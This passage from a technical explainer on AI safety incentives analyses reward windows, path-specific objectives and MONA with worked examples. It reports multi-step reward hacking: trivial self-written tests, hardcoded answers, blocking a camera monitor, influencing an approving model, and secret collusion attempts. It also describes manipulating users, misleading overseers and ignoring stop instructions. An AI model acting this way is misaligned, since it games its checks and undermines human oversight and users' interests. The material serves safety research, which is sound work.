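This difference has no consequences with the original numbers, because under one-step windows the first reply is plain and every user stays neutral. But if susceptible users gave a teaser an immediate rating of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the teaser would be the best first reply on U1 alone. Half of all users would then end up hooked, although no one had rewarded the assistant for hooking them. If the second exchange were with a new user, that user's state would not depend on the first reply. The first user would still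 leave hooked, because the missing arrow concerns only the state in which the second exchange begins.

The two reasons require different evidence. Showing that the influence is absent means showing that nothing carries over between exchanges, such as a returning user, a shared file or a memory of the conversation. The evidence that it is unscored has to come from what is scored during training. A repeated diagram looks the same in both cases, so anyone who bases an argument on one should state which reason applies.

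### The boxed myopic agent

One proposed design relies on both reasons at different times. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which would need far too much computation to run. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward within the current episode.

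The walls are meant to stop the agent's text from affecting the outside world until the door opens, so no path leads from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Between episodes, the operator leaves, may act on what the screen displayed, and later returns from a world that this may have changed. The paper's diagram includes arrows for this influence. The agent has no control incentive on the outside world because it is optimised only for the current episode's rewards, which are fixed by the time the door opens. Its actions could still have side effects on the outside world.

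The operator is inside the room, so the design leaves the agent with a control incentive on the operator's beliefs. Cohen and colleagues accept this, writing that the agent has an incentive to give a convincing solution and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. In the terms used here, each episode is an unrolled diagram with full windows, and the series of episodes is a repeated diagram.

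The agent also learns its own model of the world, which may contain paths that the designers' diagram lacks. For example, it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then consider tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later alter that memory. If no one has ever tampered with the memory, past experience fits this belief as well as the correct one. Cohen and colleagues respond by giving lower prior probability to models that need more memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that a sufficiently accurate model needs extra memory if it also tracks how the outside world affects the current rewards. On this assumption, they prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. They conclude that "nice" properties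 of a causal influence diagram don't immediately show that the agent will behave nicely.

Whether copies of an agent are independent is also an empirical question. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### Planning in a short diagram and acting in a long one

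The usual repeated diagram leaves out the influence between steps. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids this by drawing two diagrams for the same agent. The learning-world diagram is unrolled and shows the agent acting in its real environment and recording what it observes. The planning-world diagram represents the problem the agent solves to choose an action. It starts from the current state, uses the agent's learned predictions and contains the utility nodes. The agent takes the best action from the planning world in its real environment, and can then build a new planning world from the state it has reached.

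One of Holtman's agents plans only a fixed number of steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. If the assistant planned one reply ahead, its first planning world would contain T, D1 and U1, and its second would contain S, D2 and U2, matching the two copies of the repeated diagram. The learning world would still contain the arrow D1 → S, so a reader comparing it with the planning worlds could see that D1 influences S and that the planner ignores this influence.

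Holtman considers a short horizon a safety feature, because the agent will not develop new capabilities that bring reward only after the horizon. This limits what the agent does as a means to later reward, but not its side effects. If a teaser's immediate rating were 1.2, the one-step planner would still hook susceptible users. Holtman describes a similar problem with a stop button that works in the learning world but has no effect in the planning world. The agent has no direct incentive to stop people from pressing the button, but if its predictions are wrong in a particular way, the best action in the planning world might damage the button's mechanism in the real world.

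Rebuilding the planning world at every step can also make a plan go wrong when windows overlap. For example, the assistant expected 2.3 points from the first two ratings and got 1.5. An agent that plans this way need not reach an equilibrium between time steps, because it may later write a different second reply from the one it planned.

### When the score is an estimate of later reward

A short diagram can also mislead when its utility node is an estimate. Carey gives a Q-learning example, credited to Paul Christiano. In Q-learning, the agent learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action in each state. Carey draws the Q-learner in two ways. In the first, the decision is optimised for the actual reward. The next state lies on the path from the decision to that reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on it. In the second, the decision is optimised for the estimate, which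 depends only on the current state and the action. The next state is not on a path to the utility, so any influence on it is a side effect.

Suppose training on whole conversations has given the assistant estimates of 2.3 for sending a teaser to a susceptible user and 2.0 for sending a plain reply. The second kind of drawing then contains T, D1 and the estimate, with S as a side branch, so it admits no control incentive on S. But the assistant still sends teasers to exactly the users they will hook, because the 2.3 already includes the effect of the hooked state on U2.

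Carey observes that both drawings describe the same physical reality, so a harmful influence in the second may still be finely tuned to the agent's objective. Removing this dependence on modelling choices is an open research question. For scored windows, this dependence means that removing the node U2 from the drawing is not enough if the remaining score was learned from U2.

### One policy and two ratings

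So far, each reply has had its own rule, and either rule could change independently of the other. In practice, a single set of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, usually produces both replies. Holtman's diagrams partly reflect this, since they have several decision nodes but the same policy function must appear above all of them. A policy-level diagram goes further and makes the choice of parameters the only decision.

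One-step windows are harder to represent in this diagram. Deleting U2 would remove the control incentive on S, but every rule for the second reply would then be optimal, so both ratings have to count. The solution is to count U2 for some of the routes by which the parameters affect it and not for others. There are four routes from Π to a rating:

| Route | Counted under one-step windows? |
|---|---|
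| Π → D1 → U1 | Yes |
| Π → D2 → U2 | Yes |
| Π → D1 → S → U2 | No |
| Π → D1 → S → D2 → U2 | No |

U2 counts to the extent that the parameters change the rule for the second reply. It does not count to the extent that they change the first reply and so the state in which the second exchange begins. To calculate this, let θ be the current parameters and θ′ a proposed replacement. Let $\bar S_\theta$ be the user's state after a first reply chosen with the current parameters. The score of the replacement is

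$$J(\theta';\theta)=E\big[\,U_1(D_1^{\theta'})\,\big]+E\big[\,U_2(\bar S_\theta,\;D_2^{\theta'}(\bar S_\theta))\,\big]$$

The proposed parameters are used to choose both replies, but the state still comes from the current parameters. In code, a stop-gradient can have this effect by treating a computed value as a constant.

Suppose the current parameters are the best ones for the whole conversation. Susceptible users get a teaser first, and all second replies are plain. U1 averages 0.9 and U2 averages 1.25, for a total of 2.15. Changing the first reply to plain for everyone raises U1 to 1.0. The formula still uses the old state, in which half of all users are hooked, so U2 still counts as 1.25 and the score rises to 2.25. But after the change nobody becomes hooked, and the real total is 2.0. Going back to teasers for susceptible users would then score only 1.9, so the first reply stays plain.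 This is the same result as the equilibrium between time steps under one-step windows.

### Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective counts an action's effects along some routes and ignores the others. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines it for one decision at a time. The designer selects the arrows whose effects should count, a default action $\bar a$, and a policy π for the later decisions. To score an action $a$, the designer lets the change from $\bar a$ to $a$ spread only along the selected arrows. Every other arrow carries the value it would have had under $\bar a$. The objective is the resulting change in total reward.

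The purpose is to protect what the paper calls delicate state, meaning variables that are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. If Z stands for the delicate variables, the objective is equal, up to a constant, to

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the agent does $a$ but the delicate variables develop as they would have under $\bar a$. It has the same nested form as the test for a control incentive, but here the agent maximises it.

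For the first reply, we treat S as the delicate variable, use a plain reply as the default, and assume the second reply is always plain. A teaser then scores 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 and a plain reply scores 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, for both kinds of user. U2 adds 1.0 to both scores, so the difference of 0.2 comes entirely from U1. By the second decision, S has already happened, so the assistant chooses the best reply for the user's actual state.

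The agent is optimal for a modified model that omits some of the arrows present in the real world, so one has to read its incentives from the modified graph. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows from actions to delicate variables. They also remove the arrows from the rest of the state to later delicate variables, because an action could otherwise affect those variables indirectly by changing the rest of the state.

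In this example, a path-specific objective and a one-step window give the same first reply, but only because all of D1's influence on U2 passes through S. If the second rating also depended on whether the first answer was complete, that effect would not pass through S, so a path-specific objective would count it and a one-step window would not. A window excludes all rewards from a certain point onwards, while a path-specific objective can cover a long period and exclude only certain routes of influence.

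The paper's simplest test is a grid world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The agent with the path-specific objective plans as though the person would stay put, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. It responds to changes in the person's position but doesn't use that position as a means to its reward.

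### Choosing the default

The policy-level score J used the current parameters as the default, which keeps the user's state up to date as training proceeds. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that standard convergence results require a default that does not depend on the current policy. A fixed default meets this requirement, but if it is "always plain" for the whole policy, the user in the scoring formula is always neutral. In the variant with an immediate rating of 1.2, the assistant would still tease susceptible users, but training would never score its second replies to hooked users, who might then get a second teaser, rated 0.7, instead of a plain reply rated 1.5. Defining the objective separately for each decision avoids this problem, because each decision starts from the actual state.

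The values under the default also have to be estimated. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate variables usually develop, or holding them at their present values. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot in general identify the exact quantity. For example, if a user's loyalty affects clicks both directly and through preferences, the calculation may need the same user to be more loyal for one effect and less loyal for the other. A simulator can compute this combination, which nobody can observe in a real user.

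### The condition for safe use

Even a perfectly estimated path-specific objective removes only the reason to influence the delicate variables. It is safe only if those variables are also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to harm them. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily if one presses the right spots but stays shut if one fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. If being hooked is bad for the user, the user's state in the 1.2 variant is not stable. A teaser scores 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 on the path-specific objective, against 2.0 for a plain reply, and susceptible users become hooked as a side effect.

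Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated content recommender, where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately build. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before. None of them stopped the drift, some of which occurred even when recommendations were random. They also tested an earlier method that moves recommenders between separate groups of users at each step, so that a recommender does not immediately benefit from its own influence. This method reduced drift at first but eventually led to more, because it made the recommendations more accurate. It also weakened the control incentive without removing it, because the recommenders returned to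 the same users after a fixed number of steps.

One harmful example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but proving stability is an open problem. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for things that can be isolated, such as the code of a reward function, or that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The assumption about political preferences is less convincing for a recommender because, as they point out, the content a user finds most interesting may also be the content that would radicalise that user.

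Where unintended drift is the main concern, Carey suggests an impact measure, which penalises moving a variable away from a baseline. In the 1.2 variant, a penalty of 0.3 for leaving the user in any state but neutral, counted in the first reply's window, would reduce the teaser's score to 0.9, so the assistant would choose the plain reply, which scores 1.0. But the penalty is itself a utility node downstream of S, so the assistant would again have a control incentive on the user's state, this time to keep it neutral.

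## Control incentives when later rewards are excluded

Excluding later ratings from the rewards a reply is optimised for cannot add to the variables on which a diagram admits a control incentive. In a specific model with numerical values, though, dropping a rating can create a control incentive. MONA, the training method that scores each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, relies on the result about diagrams.

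### Fewer scored rewards, fewer paths

Take the graph for a single decision D, in which all other decisions are chance nodes. Let C(W) be the set of variables on which this graph admits a control incentive when the scored window is W. By the path criterion, X is in C(W) exactly when a directed path from D through X ends at a utility node in W. Now take a smaller window W′, whose members all belong to W as well. Any path that ends in W′ also ends in W, so

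$$W' \subseteq W \;\Rightarrow\; C(W') \subseteq C(W)$$

This is the whole proof, and it needs no numbers. It also shows that removing U2 from the window removes the variables that lie on a path to U2 but not on a path to any other scored utility.

With full windows, the set for the first reply contains S, U1, U2 and D2. D2 is included because the first reply can influence the second through the user's state. With W(D1) = {U1}, the set contains only U1. More generally, if all arrows run forwards in time, ending a window early excludes everything that happens after its last reward, because later events cannot affect a reward that has already arrived.

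### A dropped reward can create an incentive

Excluding a reward can create a control incentive. Suppose D is either 0 or 1, X copies D, and the two utilities are U1 = X and U2 = −X. If both count, their sum is always 0. Both choices are optimal, and giving X the value it would have had under the other choice leaves the sum at 0, so there is no control incentive on X. If only U1 counts, the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under a choice of 0 lowers the utility to 0, so there is now a control incentive on X.

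This is consistent with the result about graphs, because the path D → X → U1 is present under both windows and the graph therefore admits the incentive in both cases. Shortening the window can create an incentive only if the graph already admitted it under the longer window.

Exact cancellation is a special case, and later rewards can also cancel only part of an earlier gain. Let X be whether an assistant sounds more certain than it should. Users immediately rate the confident answer one point higher, then take points off a later rating when they discover the mistake. If they take off 0.9, overclaiming gains the assistant 0.1 points in total, but it gains a full point if training ignores the later rating. If they take off 2, overclaiming loses a point in total, so the assistant is honest under full windows but overclaims under the short one. A short window can therefore exclude the only rewards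 that count against a harmful action.

### The theorem behind MONA

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues apply the path criterion to an agent that takes a series of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does) optimises the action $a_i$ for all the rewards from step i to the last step T. MONA optimises it for two numbers only, the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval reward $r_i^A$:

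$$W_{\text{ordinary}}(a_i)=\{r_i,\dots,r_T\} \qquad W_{\text{MONA}}(a_i)=\{r_i^I,\,r_i^A\}$$

According to their Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent choosing $a_i$ has a control incentive on the states $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and the rewards $r_i, \dots, r_T$. Under MONA, the agent has such incentives only on $s_i$ and on the two numbers it is scored on, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, which leaves out every later state and reward.

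In the graph, each action affects a state, and each state affects the next state and its own reward. For the ordinary agent and any step j from i onwards, this gives the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The reward $r_j$ is in the window, so the criterion covers both $s_j$ and $r_j$. For the MONA agent, two short paths run from the action through $s_i$, one ending at $r_i^I$ and the other at $r_i^A$. Together they cover the three nodes named in the theorem. The later rewards are no longer utility nodes, and no path leads from a later state or reward to either of the two nodes that are. There is therefore no control incentive on any of them. (The last line of the printed proof refers to nodes with "j > M", which should be j > i.)

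The theorem's wording is slightly too strong for ordinary agents, because a path in the graph shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, an ordinary agent whose later rewards were all constant would have no incentive to control later states. MONA's safety argument depends on the claim that MONA removes incentives, which doesn't have this problem because it rests on missing paths.

The numbering of the states also needs care. In the theorem, the proof and the caption of the accompanying diagram, $s_i$ is a state that $a_i$ influences. In the paper's equations, $s_i$ is the state in which the agent chooses $a_i$, and the action then leads to $s_{i+1}$. An action can't influence the state it starts from, so the list of incentives changes if one uses the equations' numbering:

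| Agent | Numbering in the proof: rewards depend on the state the action produces | Numbering in the equations: rewards depend on the starting state and the action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and $r_i, \dots, r_T$ | $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ and $r_i, \dots, r_T$ |
| MONA | $s_i$, $r_i^I$, $r_i^A$ | $r_i^I$, $r_i^A$ |

The difference reflects whether the overseer sees an action's immediate result before scoring it. In the comments on the MONA blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, a co-author recommends showing the overseer this result when an agent operates a computer, to avoid simple errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. When the overseer sees the result, the graph admits a control incentive on it.

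### The short window in the two-reply example

The two-reply example follows the equations' numbering, because U1 depends on the first reply and not on the state S it leaves behind. When the first reply's window contains only U1, the reply is plain for everyone, as before, and every user stays neutral. Changing S leaves U1 at 1.0, so there is no longer a control incentive on S.

Suppose instead that all users give a teaser an immediate rating of 1.1 rather than 0.8. The first reply is then always a teaser, which makes susceptible users hooked and the rest irritated. Feeding in the neutral state would still leave U1 at 1.1, so there is no control incentive on S. The changes in S are a side effect, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

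A short window can have worse side effects than a long one. If the immediate rating of a teaser is 1.05, optimising over full windows gives users who aren't susceptible a plain reply, because its total rating of 2.0 beats the teaser's 1.05 + 0.9 = 1.95. One-step windows exclude the teaser's lower second rating, so these users get a teaser, which irritates them.

### The approval reward

An agent that looks only at immediate rewards may be of little use for tasks that take many steps. MONA's approval reward is meant to make up for this. The overseer has to estimate how useful an action will be later without checking what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-reward", as opposed to "foresight-via-optimization", in which the agent learns through training which early actions lead to high rewards later.

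The overseer can ask the agent to explain its action, and can also consult another AI model or commission research into the likely consequences. Farquhar and colleagues point out that Everitt and colleagues' content recommender is a special case of MONA in which predicted clicks serve as the approval and real clicks don't count.

With the original ratings, a teaser loses 0.2 points on U1, so it comes back when its approval is more than 0.2 higher than that of a plain reply. Suppose the overseer's approval is a forecast of U2, on the assumption that the second reply will be plain. The overseer thinks the user is susceptible with probability p. The forecast after a plain reply is 1.0, and the forecast after a teaser is

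$$1.5p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 + 0.6p$$

The teaser scores higher if 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.6p is more than 2.0, which requires p to be above one half. An overseer who can tell which users are susceptible therefore restores the policy that is optimal under full windows, which averages 2.15. An overseer who knows only that half of all users are susceptible gives both replies a total score of 2.0, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either.

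Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the approval equals the expected future reward under an optimal policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task. If the approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy instead, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the example, an expert who always writes plain replies averages 2.0. Scoring each first reply by an accurate forecast of what the expert's second reply would earn raises the average to 2.15.

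The assistant has no control incentive on S here, because the approval depends on the overseer's forecast of S, not on S itself. But it still sends teasers to the users they will hook. The same thing happened when the first reply's score was a learned estimate of later reward, although training had learned that estimate from real second ratings. Under MONA, the assistant sends teasers only if the overseer expects them to be useful, and an overseer who considers hooking users harmful can mark them down.

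Such an overseer can also prevent side effects. In the variant where everyone rates a teaser 1.1 at first, the assistant sends plain replies if the overseer's approval for a teaser is more than 0.1 lower than for a plain reply. This works only for side effects that the overseer foresees.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when it takes at least two steps and no single step would be enough alone. They tested whether MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking in a coding task with two steps, like the two replies. The agent first writes ten tests for a solution to a programming problem, then writes code to pass its own tests.

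The reward for the first step is another language model's judgement of whether each test is valid and correct. The reward for the second step is the share of the tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length. No reward depends on whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent can therefore raise the second reward by writing tests that are correct but very easy, so the tests correspond to S.

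The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training, unlike MONA, also counted the second step's reward towards the first step.

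Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, as judged by separate tests that the agent hadn't written. In one especially blatant case, after about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had to sort a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It had also tried easy tests of this kind during training, but it didn't learn to rely on them.

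The experiment separates two easily confused ideas: process supervision, which gives an agent feedback on each step, and limiting the window of rewards that each decision is optimised for. Both agents received feedback on each step, but the ordinary agent still wrote useless tests because its choice of tests was also optimised for the later reward for the code. The other agent avoided this because its window excluded that reward.

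Another experiment shows that training may not find a multi-step strategy even when it would earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to make the agents take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, some of them secret, but in the end each bid up to its own limit, just as under MONA. The researchers suspect that problems with the training set-up caused this. Because the agents didn't end up colluding under ordinary training, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

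### Blocking the camera

The third experiment is a grid world, usually four by four, in which an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. It can earn more by first blocking the camera's view with a box, because it can then push both boxes into the hole.

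To simulate approval, Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy for the intended task. They scored each move by the future reward expected from following this policy afterwards, and added random noise to represent an overseer with poor foresight. They then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps ahead for which the agent optimises, from 1 to 50.

| Approval | One-step horizon | Longer horizons |
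|---|---|---|
| Exact | The agent pushes in one box, as intended | The agent blocks the camera more often |
| Noisy | The agent does the intended task less reliably | Some horizon gives good performance without blocking, but beyond it blocking appears |
| None | The agent doesn't solve the task | The agent learns the task, and blocks the camera less than with very noisy approval |

The length of a safe horizon depended on how much work the hack took. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to block the camera. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to use in practice, because designers won't know how many steps an unknown hack takes.

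MONA stops rewarding the hack even when the agent already knows it. To test whether MONA works only because a short-sighted agent never discovers the hack, the researchers used it to train a neural network that started with a policy of always blocking the camera. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network trained from scratch.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures for the neural-network version, taken from data that the original team released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and collected both boxes in 91.5% of cases, and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast but aren't an independent replication, because Heath didn't repeat the full training runs. The conditions were also nearly ideal, since the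 approval was based on a policy that already solves the task in the intended way.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA removes utility nodes from the window and also adds the approval node, which has incoming arrows of its own. The result about shrinking windows applies to two windows in the same graph, so it doesn't cover these new arrows. If later events influence the approval, the agent can again gain by influencing those events.

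Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Very safe, but rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Quite safe, and allows plans the overseer can judge but not execute |
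| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task, really or in a simulator, and uses the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary training, except for real-world features the simulator lacks |
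| Has the agent finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

In the last three, the approval depends on what happens after the action. The researchers tested one such design in another two-step task. After the agent's first step, a frozen model (one that training no longer changed) finished the task, and the result was used as the approval for that first step. Multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent no longer had a reason to help its later self earn a reward, but it learned to write its first step to influence the frozen model's decision. In the graph, the path runs from the agent's action through the frozen model's decision to the approval. Removing a later reward from the window therefore does little if the approval depends on that same reward.

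Real overseers will often use a learned model to predict which actions are good. Heath tried this in the grid world with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

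This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's training runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings were run only once. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the hack back.

### Single-step hacks and lost performance

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step, such as flattering a user in a single reply. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote code that checked for each test in turn and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This gave no advantage in the end, because the code was long and the reward included a penalty for length.

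Much therefore depends on how the designer defines a step. If the designer treated the two-reply conversation as one step, its immediate reward would be U1 + U2, and susceptible users would get teasers again. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They argue for the method on the grounds that single actions are easier to judge than long plans and usually do less harm.

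The agent can gain by influencing the approval itself, since the theorem lists $r_i^A$ among the control incentives. In the two-reply example, the assistant might gain by persuading the overseer that a user is probably susceptible. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues objected that agents might learn to impress the overseer without getting anything done. One of the authors replied that a fairly weak agent would more likely be a little inefficient, because an overseer who had approved a wrong click would then approve going back. This is plausible for booking a restaurant table, but less reassuring for a system that can mislead its overseer, because the overseer might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

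The other main drawback is lower performance. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to use a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. If the overseer thinks a susceptible user is probably not susceptible, the assistant sends a plain reply and earns 2.0 instead of 2.3. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and only later understood that it was brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it, because no human overseer would have approved it. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the AI systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct in other ways.

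Another commenter asked whether the overseer might as well choose the actions directly. A co-author replied that the agents in both language-model tasks ended training better than the models they started from. The coding task is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the agent had been told to program badly but the model that scored its tests had not.

An agent trained with MONA may still carry out a multi-step hack. The first step may earn reward immediately, as the teaser does when its first rating is 1.1, and a later step can then exploit the result. The agent may also have goals that extend beyond the window. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than a deliberately optimised one, because strategies that look good over a long period while doing harm are hard to find by chance. Their experiments don't test this in realistic conditions. The team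 tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project but found it too difficult to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models.

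## Response incentives when later rewards are excluded

Shortening a decision's window also changes which facts the decision depends on. With full windows, the assistant uses a user's susceptibility to teasers to choose the first reply. If only the first rating counts, the assistant has no incentive to consider that fact. This is desirable in the two-reply example, but for the same reason an assistant may ignore an instruction to stop.

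### How an observation becomes useless

In a graph with one decision D, an observation X is useless if it is d-separated from every utility node downstream of D, given D and the other observations. Everitt and colleagues state this condition for all the utilities in the diagram. With a scored window, it becomes

$$X \perp W(D) \mid \{D\}\cup \mathrm{Obs}(D)\setminus\{X\}$$

Here ⊥ means "d-separated from", Obs(D) is the set of observations at D, and the condition considers only utility nodes downstream of D. If the condition holds, then for any values of the model's parameters, D has an optimal decision rule that does not depend on X.

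In the two-reply example, every open path from the trait T to a rating ends at U2. When U2 is outside the window, T is useless, so the best rule ignores it. The value of information of an observation is how much the best expected sum falls if the decision cannot use that observation. For T, this value is 0.15 under full windows and 0 under one-step windows.

The same reasoning applies to any single-decision graph. The known variables in the condition do not depend on the window, so removing a utility only removes possible endpoints for open paths. Every observation that is useful under a smaller window is therefore also useful under the larger one. Since a response incentive on a variable requires a directed path from it to a useful observation, shrinking the window cannot make the graph admit a response incentive on any new variable.

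Removing such responses can be desirable. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a recruiter that wants as many of its candidates as possible to be hired. If gender affects who is hired, the recruiter does best by treating men and women differently. A reward window that closes before the hiring decision would remove that reason for treating them differently.

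However, the condition guarantees only that some optimal rule ignores the observation. If all users gave both first replies an immediate rating of 1.0, both would be optimal on U1 alone. Sending teasers only to susceptible users would then be as good as any other rule, and an assistant that had already learned to do so would not increase U1 by stopping.

### A trait that also predicts the first rating

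T is still useful if it affects a reward inside the window. In the earlier variant, susceptible users give a teaser an immediate rating of 1.2. This adds the arrow T → U1, a path that stays open whatever the assistant knows. When only U1 counts, teasing just the susceptible users gives an average of 1.1, while no rule that ignores T averages more than 1.0.

Dropping the second rating can even create a response to T. Suppose the best second rating a hooked user would give were 0.7 instead of 1.5. A teaser would then earn a total of 1.9 from a susceptible user, against 2.0 for a plain reply, so everyone would get a plain reply under full windows. Under one-step windows, susceptible users would get teasers. The graph admits a response incentive on T under both windows, but with these numbers only the one-step window produces one.

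### Observations that correct other observations

An observation can also be useful without affecting any reward, by helping the assistant interpret another observation. Suppose the assistant cannot see the trait T directly. It sees a flag R meant to show T, but a random fault N flips the flag for half the users. It also sees a log M, which records whether the flag was flipped.

On its own, the flag gives no information about the user, because it is wrong half the time. The flag and the log together reveal T exactly. With the ratings from the last example, the log is therefore worth 0.1 points even if only U1 counts, although neither the fault nor the log affects any rating. In the graph, the path is

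M ← N → R ← T → U1

R is a collider, and the path is open because the assistant sees R.

The log also has a response incentive. If someone changes the log entry but not the flag, the assistant infers the wrong trait and writes the other reply. Changing the fault itself changes both the flag and the log. These changes cancel, so the assistant still infers the right trait and writes the same reply. If the assistant observed the fault directly instead of reading the log, the fault would therefore be valuable to observe but have no response incentive.

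This depends on the correction being exact. If the fault blanked the flag instead of flipping it, the assistant would have to treat both types of user alike whenever the fault occurred. One type would then get a different reply than it would have without the fault, so the fault would have a response incentive. The graph admits this incentive in both versions, but it is present only when the fault blanks the flag.

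Such corrections can form long chains. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the general construction, in which a decision must combine a series of scrambled bits to recover the one bit that determines its reward. Listing only the variables that affect the scored rewards can therefore miss others that a short-window decision may respond to.

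### A stop instruction

Everitt and colleagues point out that some response incentives are desirable, such as an incentive to respond to a shutdown button. A short reward window can remove these incentives too.

Suppose an assistant is partway through a task and the user may tell it to stop. Stopping gives a reward of 0. Continuing gives an immediate reward of 0.2, but if the user has told the assistant to stop, it also gives a reward of −1.0 later, when the user discovers that the assistant continued.

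| Has the user said stop? | Continuing: reward inside the short window | Continuing: reward after it closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Yes | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

If both rewards count, the assistant continues until the user tells it to stop. If only the immediate reward counts, it continues whether or not the user tells it to stop, because the immediate reward is 0.2 for continuing and 0 for stopping. The instruction affects only the later reward, so it is irrelevant to a decision optimised only for the immediate reward.

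The original two-reply example has the same structure. The trait and the instruction both inform a decision about a later reward, and neither predicts the immediate one. A short window therefore removes both the unwanted response to the trait and the wanted response to the instruction, and the graph does not distinguish between the two.

Carey gives the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after the user has asked. A short reward window removes the incentive to prevent the request if the rewards that depend on the request come too late to count for earlier replies. But it also removes the incentive to comply with the request if the penalty for ignoring it comes too late to count.

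One remedy is to put a penalty for disobedience inside the window, for example through an overseer's approval. The penalty must be more than 0.2 and depend on the instruction. If the overseer takes off 0.3 only for continuing after a stop instruction, the assistant obeys. If the overseer takes off 0.3 whenever the assistant continues, the assistant always stops, so it still ignores the instruction.

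Some instructions remain useful without a special penalty because they carry information about immediate rewards. Van Merwijk and colleagues analyse a model in which a person suggests each action to an AI system. The person's preferences, which the system can't see, influence both the suggestion and the next reward. The suggestion can therefore be valuable even with a one-step window, which includes that reward.

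### Information for a later decision

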